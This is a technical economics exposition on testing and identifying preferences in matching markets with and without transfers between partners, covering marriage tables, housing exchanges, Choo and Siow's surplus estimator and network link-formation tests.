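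No strict preferences make the table stable. In the general proof, once a route leaves a cycle, each further step must lead to a match that the type shared by the step's two cells prefers. On a route between two cycles, that type would have to prefer each match to the other, which is impossible.

If no two cycles are connected, the observer can construct preferences that fit the table. These preferences point in one direction around each cycle and away from the cycle everywhere else, and each type prefers its actual partners to all others.

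### When partners can pay each other

Now change one number in the example, so that no M1 man has a W2 wife:

| | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| M2 | 0 | 22 | 41 |
| M3 | 13 | 91 | 0 |

The one remaining minimal cycle runs through all six nonzero cells, so the table fits stable matching without payments (NTU). Whether it also fits stable matching with lossless, unlimited payments (TU) depends on total surplus, because a matching is stable under TU exactly when it maximizes total surplus.

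Suppose one M1 man moves from a W3 wife to a W1 wife, one M3 man from a W1 wife to a W2 wife, and one M2 man from a W2 wife to a W3 wife. Everyone still has a partner. Writing s(M1, W1) for the joint surplus of an M1 man and a W1 woman, total surplus changes by

s(M1, W1) + s(M3, W2) + s(M2, W3) − s(M1, W3) − s(M3, W1) − s(M2, W2).

If this sum is positive, the move increases total surplus; if it is negative, the opposite move does. In either case, the original table was not stable. If the sum is zero, the original table may still have the largest total, but it is not the only one that does. Echenique and colleagues require the observed table to be the unique maximum, so the cycle refutes TU.

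Conversely, a table without cycles fits TU. One assignment of surpluses that works is 1 for every kind of couple that occurs in the table and 0 for every other kind. Every observed couple then has the highest possible surplus. Without a cycle, any other distribution of couples among the same cells would change the number of people of some type, so no other table has as high a total surplus. A table thus fits TU if and only if it has no minimal cycle.

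The same condition applies to stable matchings without payments. A table can be the best stable matching for the men, or the best one for the women, if and only if it has no cycle. In the second table, suppose preferences point around the cycle so that the three men in the move above all gain. The three types of women involved then all lose. The new table is still stable because it has the same nonzero cells, so the original was not the best stable matching for the men. The opposite move shows that it was not the best one for the women either.

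Clearing houses such as the one that assigns American doctors to hospitals select a stable matching that is best for one side. An observer who has only a table of matches cannot tell whether it came from such a clearing house, which uses no payments, or from a market in which partners pay each other freely.

### What a cycle can rule out

A table with no cycles fits both TU and NTU. A table with cycles fits only NTU if the cycles are isolated from one another, and neither theory if two of them are connected. Because every table that fits TU also fits NTU, a researcher can use match data of this kind to reject free payments, but never to favour them over the absence of payments.

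A table that rules out TU, where payments are unlimited, can still come from a market with small payments. Suppose preferences make the second table stable without payments, and each type's utilities for different partners are at least 1 apart. If payments of up to 0.1 are allowed, the table stays stable, because anyone who would lose by changing partners loses at least 1 and nobody can compensate them. The theorems compare only unlimited payments with no payments and do not cover imperfectly transferable utility (ITU).

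The result also depends on the TU outcome being unique. Otherwise, the observer could suppose that every couple has the same joint surplus. The total would then be the same whoever married whom, and every table would fit TU, including the first table above, which no strict preferences can explain without payments. The claim that TU is a special case of NTU would therefore be false. Demuynck and Salman (2022), in *On the revealed preference analysis of stable aggregate matchings*, leave uniqueness out of their definition of TU, although their theorem about TU requires it.

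It is reasonable to require uniqueness. A table with a cycle can fit TU only if the surpluses around the cycle balance exactly, which would be a coincidence. NTU theory also rules out ties, by assuming strict preferences. If everyone were indifferent between all partners, any table would be stable without payments.

But the comparison between the two theories is not quite even, because NTU may have several stable matchings even when nobody is indifferent. Echenique and colleagues show that a table can be the only stable matching under NTU exactly when it has no cycle, which is also the condition for it to fit TU. The two theories would therefore fit the same tables if the observer required a unique outcome under both. So the evidence against TU in a table with one cycle is evidence that the market had more than one stable outcome.

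### Counting cells in real tables

Searching a large table for cycles is slow, but Demuynck and Salman found a simpler test. They draw a point for each type of man and woman, and a line between two types if at least one couple consists of those types. The table fits NTU if and only if every connected part of this network has at least as many types as lines, and it fits TU if and only if every connected part has more types than lines. The network for the first table above has six types and seven lines, so the table fails both tests. The network for the second has six of each, so that table fails only the TU test.

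A table with two types on each side and couples in every cell has four types and four nonzero cells, so it is inconsistent with transferable utility (TU) but consistent with nontransferable utility (NTU). A full table with three types on each side has six types and nine nonzero cells, so it is inconsistent with both. A full table with two types of men and three types of women is also inconsistent with both, because it has five types and six nonzero cells.

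This makes payments between spouses hard to test for. If the observer sorts a large population into three levels of education, he will probably find at least one couple in each of the nine cells. He must then reject both theories, so he learns nothing about payments. A single couple recorded in the wrong cell can also create a cycle.

Full tables fail partly because all the couples are treated as members of one market. Three men and three women who changed partners every year could form all nine possible couples in three years, and each year's matching could be stable without payments under the same preferences. For instance, every man might get his first choice in the first year, his second in the next and his third in the last, while every woman went from her third choice to her first. But in a table all nine kinds of couple exist at once, so a man in one kind of couple can leave his partner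 for a woman in any other.

Because a yes-or-no test is easy to fail, Demuynck and Salman also calculate the largest share of couples that can be kept in a table while making it fit NTU. They applied this measure to 1,158 Dutch couples surveyed between 1993 and 2002. When they defined types by three of four characteristics (education, height, body mass index and age), they could keep only 38 to 47 per cent of the couples. Fewer than one in a thousand random pairings of the same people allowed them to keep as large a share. The Dutch couples had clearly not paired up at random, but this is far from showing that their marriages were stable in the theory's sense.

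Using all four characteristics gave 697 types of men, and the reported share was again 47 per cent. This figure must be wrong if all these types occur in the sample. Keeping one couple for each type of man leaves a table without cycles, so at least 697 of the 1,158 couples, or 60 per cent, could stay.

### People of the same type who differ

Real tables fill up most obviously because people of the same age and education want different things, but the theorems assume that they want the same things. Under the theory without payments, if two M1 men have different types of wives, one of them must have been unable to get the wife he wanted.

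Allowing tastes to differ within a type removes the problem, but it also makes the test uninformative, because each person may like his or her present partner best, as in a single list of couples. Chiappori and Salanié note that any matching then fits TU, and hence also NTU. Defining types more finely has a similar but weaker effect, making the assumption of identical tastes more plausible and the test easier to pass. Echenique and colleagues accept that their strict conditions may be read as a negative result. Economists who want estimates instead of a test usually assume a particular distribution for the differences in taste.

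Leaving out single people also makes the theories easier to fit. Suppose some M1 men have W1 wives, while another M1 man and another W1 woman are single. Since the couples prefer marriage to being single, and everyone of a type has the same preferences, the two single people should marry each other. Their being single contradicts NTU, and also TU with a unique outcome. A census would probably contain such a pair for most common kinds of couple. Echenique and colleagues point out that marriage data often record only couples, but then the observer does not see the people who would contradict the theory.

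An observer who is prepared to assume more about preferences can still use the conditions for stability. In *Aggregate Matchings*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2010) turn these conditions into inequalities and use marriage data to estimate bounds on preferences. They extend this approach to repeated matchings in *Partial Identification in Two-Sided Matching Models*. Under both TU and NTU, the data there narrow down the preference parameters but do not identify them.

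### Markets where people exchange objects

Tenants who exchange flats must agree with each other, but the flats have no preferences. The observer sees each tenant's original and current flats. He again groups tenants into types with identical preferences, and he treats flats of the same type as interchangeable.

Tai (2026), in *Revealed Preferences of One-Sided Matching*, asks when such data fit the strict core. An outcome is in the strict core if no group of tenants could have redistributed the flats they started with so that at least one of them gained and none lost. In the test without payments, an arrow runs from each tenant to everyone who started with the type of flat she has now. A market segment is a largest possible group in which a path of arrows leads from every member to every other. The data fit if and only if tenants of the same type in the same segment end up with the same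 type of flat.

A tenant could get any flat in her segment through a chain of trades. If two tenants with the same preferences have different flats, one of them has the flat they both like less. That tenant could have arranged a chain of trades that gave her the better flat and left everyone else in the chain with a flat as good as their current one.

In marriage, the strict core would require all men of a type to have wives of the same type, and all women of a type to have husbands of the same type, which is much stricter than the cycle condition. If an M1 man preferred the type of wife another M1 man had, he could take that man's place, and the woman would have no reason to object because she regards the two men as interchangeable.

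In Tai's model with money, the observer sees what everyone paid. The data fit the model if and only if each type of flat can be given a single price so that every tenant paid or received exactly the difference in price between her old flat and her new one. Equivalently, the members of a closed chain of trades never pay out money overall. If they did, they could have exchanged the same flats among themselves and kept the money.

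In this market, some data fit a theory with payments but not the theory without them. Suppose two tenants of the same type belong to the same segment, and one ends up with a garden flat and the other with a balcony flat. These matches don't fit the theory without payments. But if the garden flat costs £1,000 more and both tenants think a garden is worth exactly £1,000 more than a balcony, neither wants to swap, so the matches fit the theory with payments.

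If the payments are hidden, the observer has nothing left to test. The observer can choose any price for each type of flat, then suppose that every tenant values each flat at its price and that tenants paid each other the differences. No group could then have done better, whatever exchanges took place. The observer can even choose a different price for every type, so that no tenant is indifferent between any two types before payments. Tai's model allows this because it does not require a unique outcome. That requirement prevents the same construction in marriage tables.

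Salman and colleagues study social housing exchanges and assume that tenants do not pay each other. They ask whether every move could have been voluntary and the outcome efficient, meaning that no reallocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If a tenant moves from flat A to flat B, they infer that everyone of her type prefers B to A. They draw an arrow from A to B if another tenant of her type still lives in A. The data are consistent with both conditions if and only if the arrows form no cycle, since tenants along a cycle could exchange flats and all be better off.

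In their simplest example, two tenants of one type start in A flats and two of another type start in B flats. One tenant from each pair then swaps flats with the other. The two who stayed would gain from the same swap, so the outcome is not efficient. Hidden payments would not explain it either, because if a paid swap made the first two tenants better off, the other two could have made the same deal.

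Salman and colleagues also test the weak core, which requires only that no group of tenants could all have gained by trading their original flats among themselves. Deciding whether data fit this condition is NP-complete, so there is unlikely to be a test that is fast in all cases. They applied both tests to lettings in 18 English local authorities, covering 2,266 tenants. The records do not follow individual tenants, so the researchers constructed possible moves from two half-years of lettings and repeated this 100 times for each authority.

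With the broadest types, 17 of the 18 authorities failed both tests every time. With the narrowest, three passed the efficiency test every time and another ten passed it at least once. Only Lambeth passed both tests throughout. The moves were the same with both sets of types, so the results changed only because the tenants were divided more finely.

If there were hidden payments, the inferred preferences can be wrong even when the data pass the efficiency test. Suppose in the simple example that only one tenant starts in a B flat, and she exchanges it for one of the two A flats. The data now pass, and the observer concludes that the two tenants who started in A flats both prefer B. But if the tenant who started in the B flat paid for the exchange, the other two may both prefer A.

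## Joint surplus: what match counts identify and what they leave open

The cycle tests give only a pass or fail. To learn more, economists let tastes differ within a type and assume how they are distributed. The size of every cell is then informative, not just whether the cell is empty. If partners can pay each other freely, the counts identify the joint surplus of each kind of couple, but not how much of it each partner would have enjoyed without a payment. Assuming that partners cannot pay each other does not, in general, identify those individual shares either.

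### The assignment model

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik worked out the theory of matching with free payments in 1971, and Gary Becker applied the same logic to marriage in 1973. Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, use a pair of linked problems to show why stable matchings maximize total surplus. In the first, a planner chooses who marries whom to maximize that surplus. In the second, the planner looks for the smallest total of net utilities that gives no pair a reason to break away.

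No pair's net utilities may add up to less than its joint surplus, so total net utility is at least the total surplus. By linear programming duality, the smallest possible total net utility equals the largest possible total surplus, so each couple that forms divides exactly its own surplus.

Only joint surplus appears in these problems, so how it divides into a man's and a woman's intrinsic utilities does not affect who marries whom. In the earlier example of two couples, Adam valued Dora at 4 and Clara at 5, Dora valued Adam at 5, and Dora kept him by paying him 2. Suppose instead that Adam values Dora at 7 and she values him at 2. Their surplus is still 9, and the same matching is stable with the same net utilities of 6 for him and 3 for her, but now he pays her 1. Adam's intrinsic ranking of the two women has reversed, which an observer who saw only the matches and the net utilities could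 not detect.

Becker focused on people who differ in a single trait, such as income. If a higher income on one side makes a higher income on the other more valuable, the richest man marries the richest woman, the second richest man marries the second richest woman, and so on. Chiappori and Salanié point out that real spouses' incomes are correlated, but far less closely than this. Even if the prediction held, an observer could learn little from the matches about the size of the surplus. The best assignment usually stays the same when surpluses change a little, so the matches give only inequalities that the surpluses must satisfy.

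### Choo and Siow's derivation

Choo and Siow (2006), in *Who Marries Whom and Why*, wanted to estimate Becker's model from marriage statistics, but researchers seldom observe payments in modern marriages, and there are too many preferences to estimate. With I types of men and J types of women, there are 2IJ preference parameters, one for each sex in every kind of couple. The data consist of IJ counts of couples and I + J counts of people, which is fewer than 2IJ in total when there are more than two types on each side. Choo and Siow therefore estimated only joint surplus, which has IJ values.

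Consider men of type x and women of type y. Let α be what marriage to a type-y woman is worth to a type-x man compared with staying single, apart from any payment. Let γ be what the marriage is worth to her, and let τ be the payment she makes to him, which is negative if he pays her. (Choo and Siow write the payment with the opposite sign, as something the husband gives.) Their systematic net utilities are

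U = α + τ and V = γ − τ.

Each man also has a random taste term for each type of wife and for staying single, drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution. His term for a type is the same for every woman of that type. Under the logit rule, the number of type-x men who want a type-y wife, divided by the number who want to stay single, is exp(U). The corresponding ratio for women is exp(V).

The payment works like a price. If more type-x men want type-y wives than there are type-y women who want them, τ falls until the two numbers agree. In equilibrium nobody who accepts the going payment has to go without a partner of the type he or she wants, so the number who want this kind of marriage on each side equals the number of couples. Writing C for that number, M0 for single men of type x and W0 for single women of type y, we get

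U = log(C / M0) and V = log(C / W0).

Adding the two equations gives the joint surplus,

s = U + V = α + γ = log(C² / (M0 · W0)).

The payment has dropped out because whatever the husband receives, the wife gives up, so Choo and Siow can estimate the surplus without seeing any payment. But for each kind of couple, the counts give only two numbers, U and V, for three unknowns, α, γ and τ. Adding any amount to τ, subtracting it from α and adding it to γ leaves the counts the same. Choo and Siow acknowledge that the counts do not identify the separate returns to men and women, or the difference between them needed to work out the payment.

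### One hundred men and one hundred women

Suppose there is one type on each side, with 100 men, 100 women and 60 couples. Forty men and forty women are single, so U and V are both log(60/40) = 0.405, and joint surplus is 0.811. Here are three of the many explanations:

| Payment from wife to husband (τ) | His intrinsic utility (α) | Her intrinsic utility (γ) | Net utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
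| 1 | −0.595 | 1.405 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| −1 | 1.405 | −0.595 | 0.405 |

In the first row, the typical man would rather be single but marries because his wife compensates him. In the last row, the same is true of the typical woman, whose husband compensates her. A payment of 1 is not extreme, since the standard deviation of a single taste term is about 1.28.

If a government banned the payments, nothing would change in the middle row. In the first row, only about 36 of the 100 men would still want to marry, compared with 80 of the women, so at most 36 couples could form. The census figures are the same in both cases, so a government cannot use them to determine whether banning dowries would leave the number of marriages unchanged or cut it by two-fifths.

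A limit on payments helps here, as it did with a single chooser. If the observer knows that no payment in either direction exceeds 0.3, then α and γ each lie between 0.105 and 0.705. He can then conclude that the typical person of either sex would rather marry than stay single. If the limit is above 0.405, he can no longer conclude this.

The example also shows that having more counts than parameters does not guarantee identification. There are three counts (men, women and couples) and two preference parameters, but the counts identify neither parameter because the numbers of men and women are given in advance and do not depend on anyone's preferences.

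### What joint surplus is good for

For some purposes, knowing the joint surplus is enough. Choo and Siow applied their model to American marriages in 1971/72 and 1981/82, using age as the type. Between 1970 and 1980, the number of unmarried men between 16 and 75 rose by 46 per cent and the number of unmarried women by 39 per cent, but the number of marriages rose by only 6.5 per cent. In the model, this gap reflects a sharp fall in the joint surplus of young couples.

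To estimate how much legal abortion had contributed, Choo and Siow compared states that had partly legalized it before the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling with states that had not. They calculated how many fewer marriages there would have been in 1971/72 if the second group had also partly legalized it. Men's marriage rates gave 196,270 and women's gave 7,080, but the two figures should be equal because every marriage in the data has one husband and one wife. The estimate based on joint surplus was about 45,440, or 1.4 per cent of all marriages. It avoids the contradiction because it uses one surplus for each kind of couple and requires the numbers of husbands and wives to match.

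We cannot tell from this estimate whether abortion made men or women less keen to marry. A fall of 0.2 in α has the same effect on the number of couples as a fall of 0.2 in γ, because the payment adjusts to spread the loss between men and women.

### Other distributions of taste

Nobody has much reason to think that tastes in partners follow a Gumbel distribution. Galichon and Salanié (2020), in *Cupid's Invisible Hand*, show that the method does not require it. They keep two of Choo and Siow's assumptions, that the market is large and that surplus is separable. Separability means that the surplus of man i and woman j takes the form

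s(x, y) + ε(i, y) + η(j, x),

where ε depends on the man and his wife's type, and η depends on the woman and her husband's type. No term depends on how this particular man and this particular woman get on.

Separability turns matching into two ordinary choice problems. Suppose a type-y woman likes type-x men unusually strongly. Her marriage to one of them produces extra surplus, but her husband gets none of it, because he competes with other type-x men who would suit her just as well. Each type-x man therefore gets the same systematic net utility U from any type-y woman, plus his own taste term. If the distribution of these taste terms is known and satisfies mild conditions, the shares of men who choose each type of wife determine U uniquely. The same holds for women and V, and the sum of U and V is again the joint surplus.

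Galichon and Salanié express this result using generalized entropy, which measures how much people gain by following their personal tastes. The stable matching maximizes total systematic surplus plus this entropy. Surplus favours couples whose observed types go well together, while entropy favours random pairing. The two must balance at the observed matching, so the surplus of a kind of couple equals the entropy lost when one more such couple forms. In Choo and Siow's case, this reduces to the logarithms above.

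The observer still has to know the distribution of tastes, and he cannot check his choice of distribution against the counts. If men's tastes are twice as dispersed as women's, the same 60 couples imply that U is 0.811 instead of 0.405, and joint surplus rises to 1.216. Both assumptions fit the counts perfectly. Galichon and Salanié accept that the surplus and the distribution cannot both be estimated freely, because there would be more parameters than cells in the table. When they returned to Choo and Siow's data, they restricted the surplus to a limited set of functions of age so they could let the dispersion of tastes vary with age and sex. The fit improved notably, and the husband's estimated share of the surplus in same-age couples rose steeply.

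In this literature, a "share of the surplus" is a share of net utility, after payments. In the example above, husband and wife have equal shares in all three rows of the table, including those in which one of them would typically rather be single without payments. A finding that husbands get a growing share therefore does not mean that they like marriage more.

Even the personal taste terms are ambiguous. Chiappori and Salanié observe that a term specific to a man and his wife's type could reflect his fondness for women of that type or their fondness for him. In the second case, women of that type compete for him, so he receives the value of their fondness through the payment.

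Some researchers make weaker assumptions about tastes and draw weaker conclusions. According to Chiappori and Salanié, Bryan Graham showed that if the taste terms are independent and identically distributed, the observer can learn whether two traits are complements without specifying the distribution. Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Partial Identification in Matching Models for the Marriage Market*, drop the logit form and look for the range of conclusions that remains. All this work concerns joint surplus and net utilities, so none of it separates α from γ.

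### When the single people are missing

An observer who has only a marriage register, and so doesn't know how many people are single, cannot tell whether the surplus from marriage is positive. Sixty couples imply a surplus of 0.811 if there are 40 single men and 40 single women, but −2.77 if there are 240 of each.

With several types, each missing number of single men affects a whole row of the table and each missing number of single women a whole column. As Chiappori, Nguyen and Salanié (2026), in *The Econometrics of Matching with Transferable Utility*, explain, the surplus becomes

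s(x, y) = 2 log C(x, y) + a(x) + b(y),

where a and b are arbitrary. A high surplus for couples of types x and y might mean only that type-x men gain a lot from any marriage.

The row and column terms cancel in comparisons between two types of men and two types of women. In the table that no strict preferences could explain without payments, M1 men had 11 wives of type W1 and 9 of type W2, while M3 men had 13 and 91. Hence

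s(M1, W1) + s(M3, W2) − s(M1, W2) − s(M3, W1) = 2 log((11 × 91) / (9 × 13)) ≈ 4.3.

M1 men and W1 women are thus complements in Becker's sense, because pairing M1 with W1 and M3 with W2 produces more total surplus than pairing M1 with W2 and M3 with W1. The counts do not show whether this difference comes from the men's preferences or the women's, because payments may differ from cell to cell.

Such estimates need a lot of data. Chiappori and colleagues calculate that a standard error of 0.1 requires at least 6,400 marriages, and more if the cells differ in size, because the smallest cell contributes most to the error. By their formula, the standard error in the example is about 1.1, so the sign of the estimate is fairly safe but its size is very uncertain. Empty cells are a worse problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Many pairs of ages had no marriages in Choo and Siow's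 data, so they smoothed the counts across neighbouring ages.

### Couples who suit each other for unrecorded reasons

Separability is a strong assumption. Chiappori and colleagues note that if 1,000 couples are all college-educated and the data record only education, it implies that one could reshuffle the husbands among the wives without changing anyone's utility. Reshuffling real couples presumably would change their utility, since many married because of a shared religion or sense of humour that the data don't record.

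Chiappori and colleagues used simulations to test how much couple-specific shocks distort the estimates. They created artificial markets of 500 men and 500 women, each with a high-school or college education. In half of the scenarios, the two levels were equally common in both sexes, and in the other half, three-quarters of the women and a quarter of the men had been to college. Every possible couple received its own random shock. Across scenarios, these shocks accounted for between 0 and 100 per cent of the variation in surplus that education did not explain. Combining these settings with weak or strong complementarity between the partners' education gave 24 scenarios. The researchers simulated each one 1,000 times and estimated the surplus with Choo and Siow's formula as if the shocks did not exist.

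The estimated surpluses were too high, and the error grew as shocks specific to a couple became more important. These shocks give everyone more chances of a good match, so more people marry and the formula overstates the systematic surplus. However, the estimated complementarity between the partners' education had very little bias, even when the shocks made up 60 per cent of the unexplained variation. Chiappori and colleagues also found little bias in how the surplus was divided between husband and wife, even at 100 per cent, in the scenarios with equal numbers in each group.

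These results are reassuring about sorting by education, but they cover favourable cases. The shocks were unrelated to education, whereas religion or family wealth may well be correlated with it. Chiappori and colleagues show that omitting a trait biases the estimates if it is correlated with the recorded ones. The finding about shares is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when the two sides of the market are symmetric, even a poor model should give equally educated partners about half each. Chiappori and colleagues add that violations of separability matter more when the numbers of men and women are very unequal.

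Jeremy Fox's work deals with unobserved traits more directly, by using many separate markets instead of one. In Chiappori and Salanié's account, his first approach does not specify how tastes are distributed. It assumes that matchings with a higher systematic surplus occur more often, and compares markets to see which matchings are frequent. In the simplest version of a later model by Fox, Hsu and Yang, the observer instead already knows the average surplus of every possible match. Variation in this surplus across markets then identifies the distribution of the complementarities between unobserved traits, which separability sets to zero. An observer can thus learn whether couples suit each other in ways the data do not record, but he still learns only about their joint surplus.

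### The same ambiguity without payments

In matching, the ambiguity remains even where payments are impossible, because a man may be single by choice or because the women he wanted turned him down. In a one-sided choice, it would disappear, since net and intrinsic utility are the same without payments.

Dagsvik (2000) built a model of this kind with logit tastes, and Konrad Menzel (2015) extended it to a broad class of taste distributions in very large markets. People in these models have a separate taste term for every individual partner, not just for every type. The resulting formula can be explained roughly as follows. A man marries a particular woman if she would have him and he likes her better than single life and every other woman who would. Under the logit rule, the chance that he picks her, given that she would have him, is exp(α) times the chance that he stays single. In a large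 market, the chance that she would have him is about exp(γ) times the chance that she stays single. Multiplying these and adding up over all pairs gives

C = M0 · W0 · exp(α + γ).

Chiappori and Salanié report Menzel's result in this form and conclude that the matches are informative only about the sum of the two utilities. For 60 couples and 40 single people on each side, the sum is log(60/1,600), or −3.28. The number of marriages would be the same whether the men's part was −1.28 and the women's −2 or the other way round, so the counts can't show which side is more eager to marry. The sum is lower than Choo and Siow's 0.811 because it refers to one particular partner. A man with 100 women to choose from may well marry even if he would rather be single than marry most of them.

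Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from mutual consent and would exist even without money. Aue, Klein and Ortega (2020), in *What Happens when Separate and Unequal School Districts Merge?*, face this problem in Budapest school admissions. They note that the assignments alone may identify only the joint surplus of student and school unless researchers restrict preferences. They use the rankings that students submit to help separate students' preferences from schools'.

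In one respect, match counts identify even less in the model without payments. In Choo and Siow's model, the observer can at least recover each side's net utility, because everyone gets the type of partner he or she wants at the going payment. If the observer also knew that partners could pay each other but that the payment happened to be zero, he would know α and γ as well. Knowing that payments are impossible is less useful, because people may then want partners they cannot get.

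How much less useful depends on whether people care about individual partners or only about their types. Suppose payments are impossible but people care only about a partner's type, as in Choo and Siow's model. With one type on each side, the 60 couples form because exactly 60 people on the less eager side want to marry. Either α is 0.405 and γ is at least as high, or γ is 0.405 and α is at least as high. The observer doesn't know which side was turned away, but he knows that the typical man and the typical woman both prefer marriage to being single. He couldn't conclude that from Menzel's formula or from Choo and Siow's.

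### When the numbers of men and women change

The two formulas also give different forecasts. Both fit the 60 couples exactly. If preferences stay the same while the population changes, they predict the following numbers of couples:

| Men | Women | Free payments (Choo and Siow) | No payments (Dagsvik and Menzel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 100 | 78 | 82 |
| 200 | 200 | 120 | 139 |

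The forecasts in Choo and Siow's column require that the surplus and the numbers of people determine a single outcome. Choo and Siow proved this only for small changes, and *Unique equilibria and substitution effects in a stochastic model* (2010) proved it in general.

When only the number of men doubles, the forecasts with and without payments are close. Men lose out without payments because each finds fewer women willing to have him, and with payments because the terms of marriage change. In the case with payments, there are now 122 single men and 22 single women, so men's net utility falls from 0.405 to −0.449 and women's rises to 1.260. Tastes have not changed, so the payment must have moved by about 0.855 in the wives' favour. The observer can thus measure a change in the payment without knowing its level. Siow (2008), in *How does the marriage market clear?*, derives the general rule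 that, for given preferences, the wife's share of the surplus rises with the ratio of single men to single women. The change in payment is half the change in the logarithm of that ratio.

The forecasts differ more when both sides double. In Choo and Siow's model the number of couples doubles too, so the proportion of people who marry stays the same, while in the other model it rises from 60 to about 70 per cent. Siow cites evidence from three societies that the size of a marriage market has no such effect, which supports Choo and Siow's formula.

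This is not good evidence that spouses pay each other. The effect of market size seems to come from people's tastes for particular individuals. In a larger market, everyone has more chances of finding someone who especially suits them, whether or not money changes hands, and simulations by Chiappori and colleagues show that couple-specific shocks raise the number of marriages in models with payments too. In a model where people care only about types, newcomers of existing types don't give anyone new options. Chiappori and Salanié wrote in 2015 that it was not well understood why the formulas differ. They also describe a more flexible equation by Ismael Mourifié and Siow that includes both formulas as special cases but does not correspond to any particular assumption about payments.

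The famine of 1959 to 1961 sharply reduced births in Sichuan, China. Because husbands there were usually about three years older than their wives, people born during the famine later had an unusually large choice of spouses. Siow, with Loren Brandt and Carl Vogel, estimated joint surpluses from the 1982 census and used them to predict marriage rates in rural Sichuan in 1990. The model predicted that famine-born men would marry more often than average, but they married less often than predicted. Siow concludes that marriages to these men produced less surplus, and suggests that early hunger had damaged their health and made them less attractive as husbands. If Choo and Siow's formula is right, the counts support the conclusion about surplus. They don't favor his explanation over the alternative that poor health had made the men less inclined to marry, because either would lower the joint surplus.

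## Testing whether payments between partners are possible

An observer can learn more about preferences from who pairs up with whom if he knows whether partners can pay each other. So far he has had to assume the answer. Economists have looked for evidence in village friendships, marriage counts and household spending. Their tests can sometimes reject the assumption that partners pass utility to each other without loss, but they cannot show that payments are impossible or that anybody made one.

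Whether payments are possible is a different question from whether somebody paid, or how much. Suppose Asha would gain 3 from a friendship with Bina, and Bina would lose 2. If Asha can transfer utility to Bina without loss, they become friends and Asha pays something between 2 and 3. An observer who knew both utilities still couldn't tell how much she paid. Now suppose each would gain 1. They become friends whether or not payments are possible, and neither needs to pay. There may therefore be few payments even in a village where everybody can pay.

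### Links that need two people's consent

Marshall (2026), in *The Econometrics of Utility Transferability in Dyadic Network Formation Models*, studies links such as friendships and loans. A household can have many of these at once, so each pair decides on its own, without the competition for partners found in a marriage market. Household i's gain from a link with household j before any payment, u(i, j), is the sum of a systematic part, which depends on the recorded characteristics of i and j, and a random taste term. The taste terms are normally distributed, and those of the two members of a pair may be correlated.

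Under transferable utility (TU), a link forms if

u(i, j) + u(j, i) ≥ 0.

Under non-transferable utility (NTU), it forms if

u(i, j) ≥ 0 and u(j, i) ≥ 0.

A model of imperfectly transferable utility (ITU) contains both. In it, a link forms if

u(i, j) + τu(j, i) ≥ 0 and τu(i, j) + u(j, i) ≥ 0.

Here τ is an exchange rate between 0 and 1, not a payment as in Choo and Siow's model. If one person gives up a unit of utility, the other receives τ units. The model is TU when τ is 1 and NTU when it is 0. Asha, who gains 3, can make up for Bina's loss of 2 only if τ is at least two-thirds.

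Gao, Li and Xu (2021), in *Logical Differencing in Dyadic Network Formation Models with Nontransferable Utilities*, give a simple case in which the two extremes differ. Compare a pair of moderately sociable people, who each value a typical friendship at 1, with a pair in which one person values it at 2 and the other, who is shy, at 0. Suppose their taste terms are independent and standard normal. Under TU only the sum of the two people's values matters, so both pairs have a 92 per cent chance of becoming friends. Under NTU both people must want the friendship, and the probability is 71 per cent for the first pair and 49 per cent for the second.

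### Why the two people's characteristics have to differ

To tell TU from NTU, the observer needs pairs whose systematic utilities have the same sum but a different split. Characteristics that always have the same value for both people, such as whether they belong to the same caste, can't provide this variation. If the data contain only such characteristics, both people have the same systematic utility, and under NTU a link forms if that utility outweighs the worse of the two taste terms. Marshall points out that this is a TU model with a different distribution of tastes.

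The partner's wealth is more useful. Suppose everyone prefers partners with larger houses. Two three-room households have the same total number of rooms as a one-room household and a five-room household. If partners can pay each other (TU), both pairs are equally likely to form a link. If they can't (NTU), the unequal pair is less likely to, because the five-room household is less willing to accept a partner with one room. A yes-or-no characteristic, such as having electricity, would not be enough, because when only one household has it, no equal pair has the same total.

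Marshall's test uses the fact that lossy payments discourage unequal links. If i gains from a link and j loses, the ITU condition becomes

u(i, j) + u(j, i) ≥ (1 − τ)u(i, j).

When the sum on the left is close to zero, i's gain is about half the gap between the two utilities. The loss therefore works like a tax on links, and the tax rises with this gap. Marshall fits the TU model and then checks whether pairs with a large estimated gap link less often than the model predicts.

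The size of the expected effect depends on the correlation between the two taste terms, which cannot be identified from TU data. Marshall therefore calculates the test statistic for many possible correlations, takes the largest value, and uses simulation to find how large that value would get by chance. In artificial networks of 100 people, the test wrongly rejected TU in 4 to 6 per cent of cases, close to the intended 5. It rejected TU almost every time when τ was 0.8 or lower, so a rejection may mean only that payments lose a fifth of their value. The simulations favoured the test, because the taste terms were normal, as the test assumes, and the systematic utilities varied continuously.

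### Seventy-five Indian villages

Marshall applied the test to data that Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues had collected in 75 villages in Karnataka, each with roughly 200 households. The data cover 12 kinds of relationship. Marshall expected TU to describe borrowing better than conversation, because a household might pay for a loan of kerosene but would hardly pay a neighbour to talk to it more. His model includes whether two households share a caste, as well as the partner's caste, number of rooms, roof, electricity supply and occupation. A second version adds similarity controls, which measure how far apart the two households are in rooms, roof, electricity and occupation. The test rejected TU in the following shares of villages:

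| Network | Without similarity controls | With similarity controls |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing or lending kerosene or rice | 39% | 20% |
| Speaking to each other the most | 43% | 32% |
| Any of the 12 relationships | 44% | 37% |

If TU held everywhere and the other assumptions were right, the test should reject it in about 5 per cent of villages. It rejects TU more often than that, so the model clearly fails somewhere. The contrast between borrowing and conversation is less clear, because it shrinks without similarity controls. The test rejects TU in 15 villages for borrowing and 24 for conversation with the controls, and in 29 and 32 without them.

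The similarity controls matter because people may like others who resemble them. Such a taste makes unequal pairs rare even when payments lose no value, and the rarity of unequal pairs is the test's evidence against TU. Marshall attributes the lower rejection rates with controls to a loss of power, since the controls make the models harder to distinguish. But a taste for similarity may have caused some false rejections when the controls were left out, so the figures with controls are safer.

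The records don't quite match the model either. For conversation, each household named the four non-relatives it spoke to most, so naming one can leave no room to name another, whereas the model treats every pair separately. The data also count a link if either household named the other, so a household may have a link that it did not report.

### How the wrong model changes the estimates

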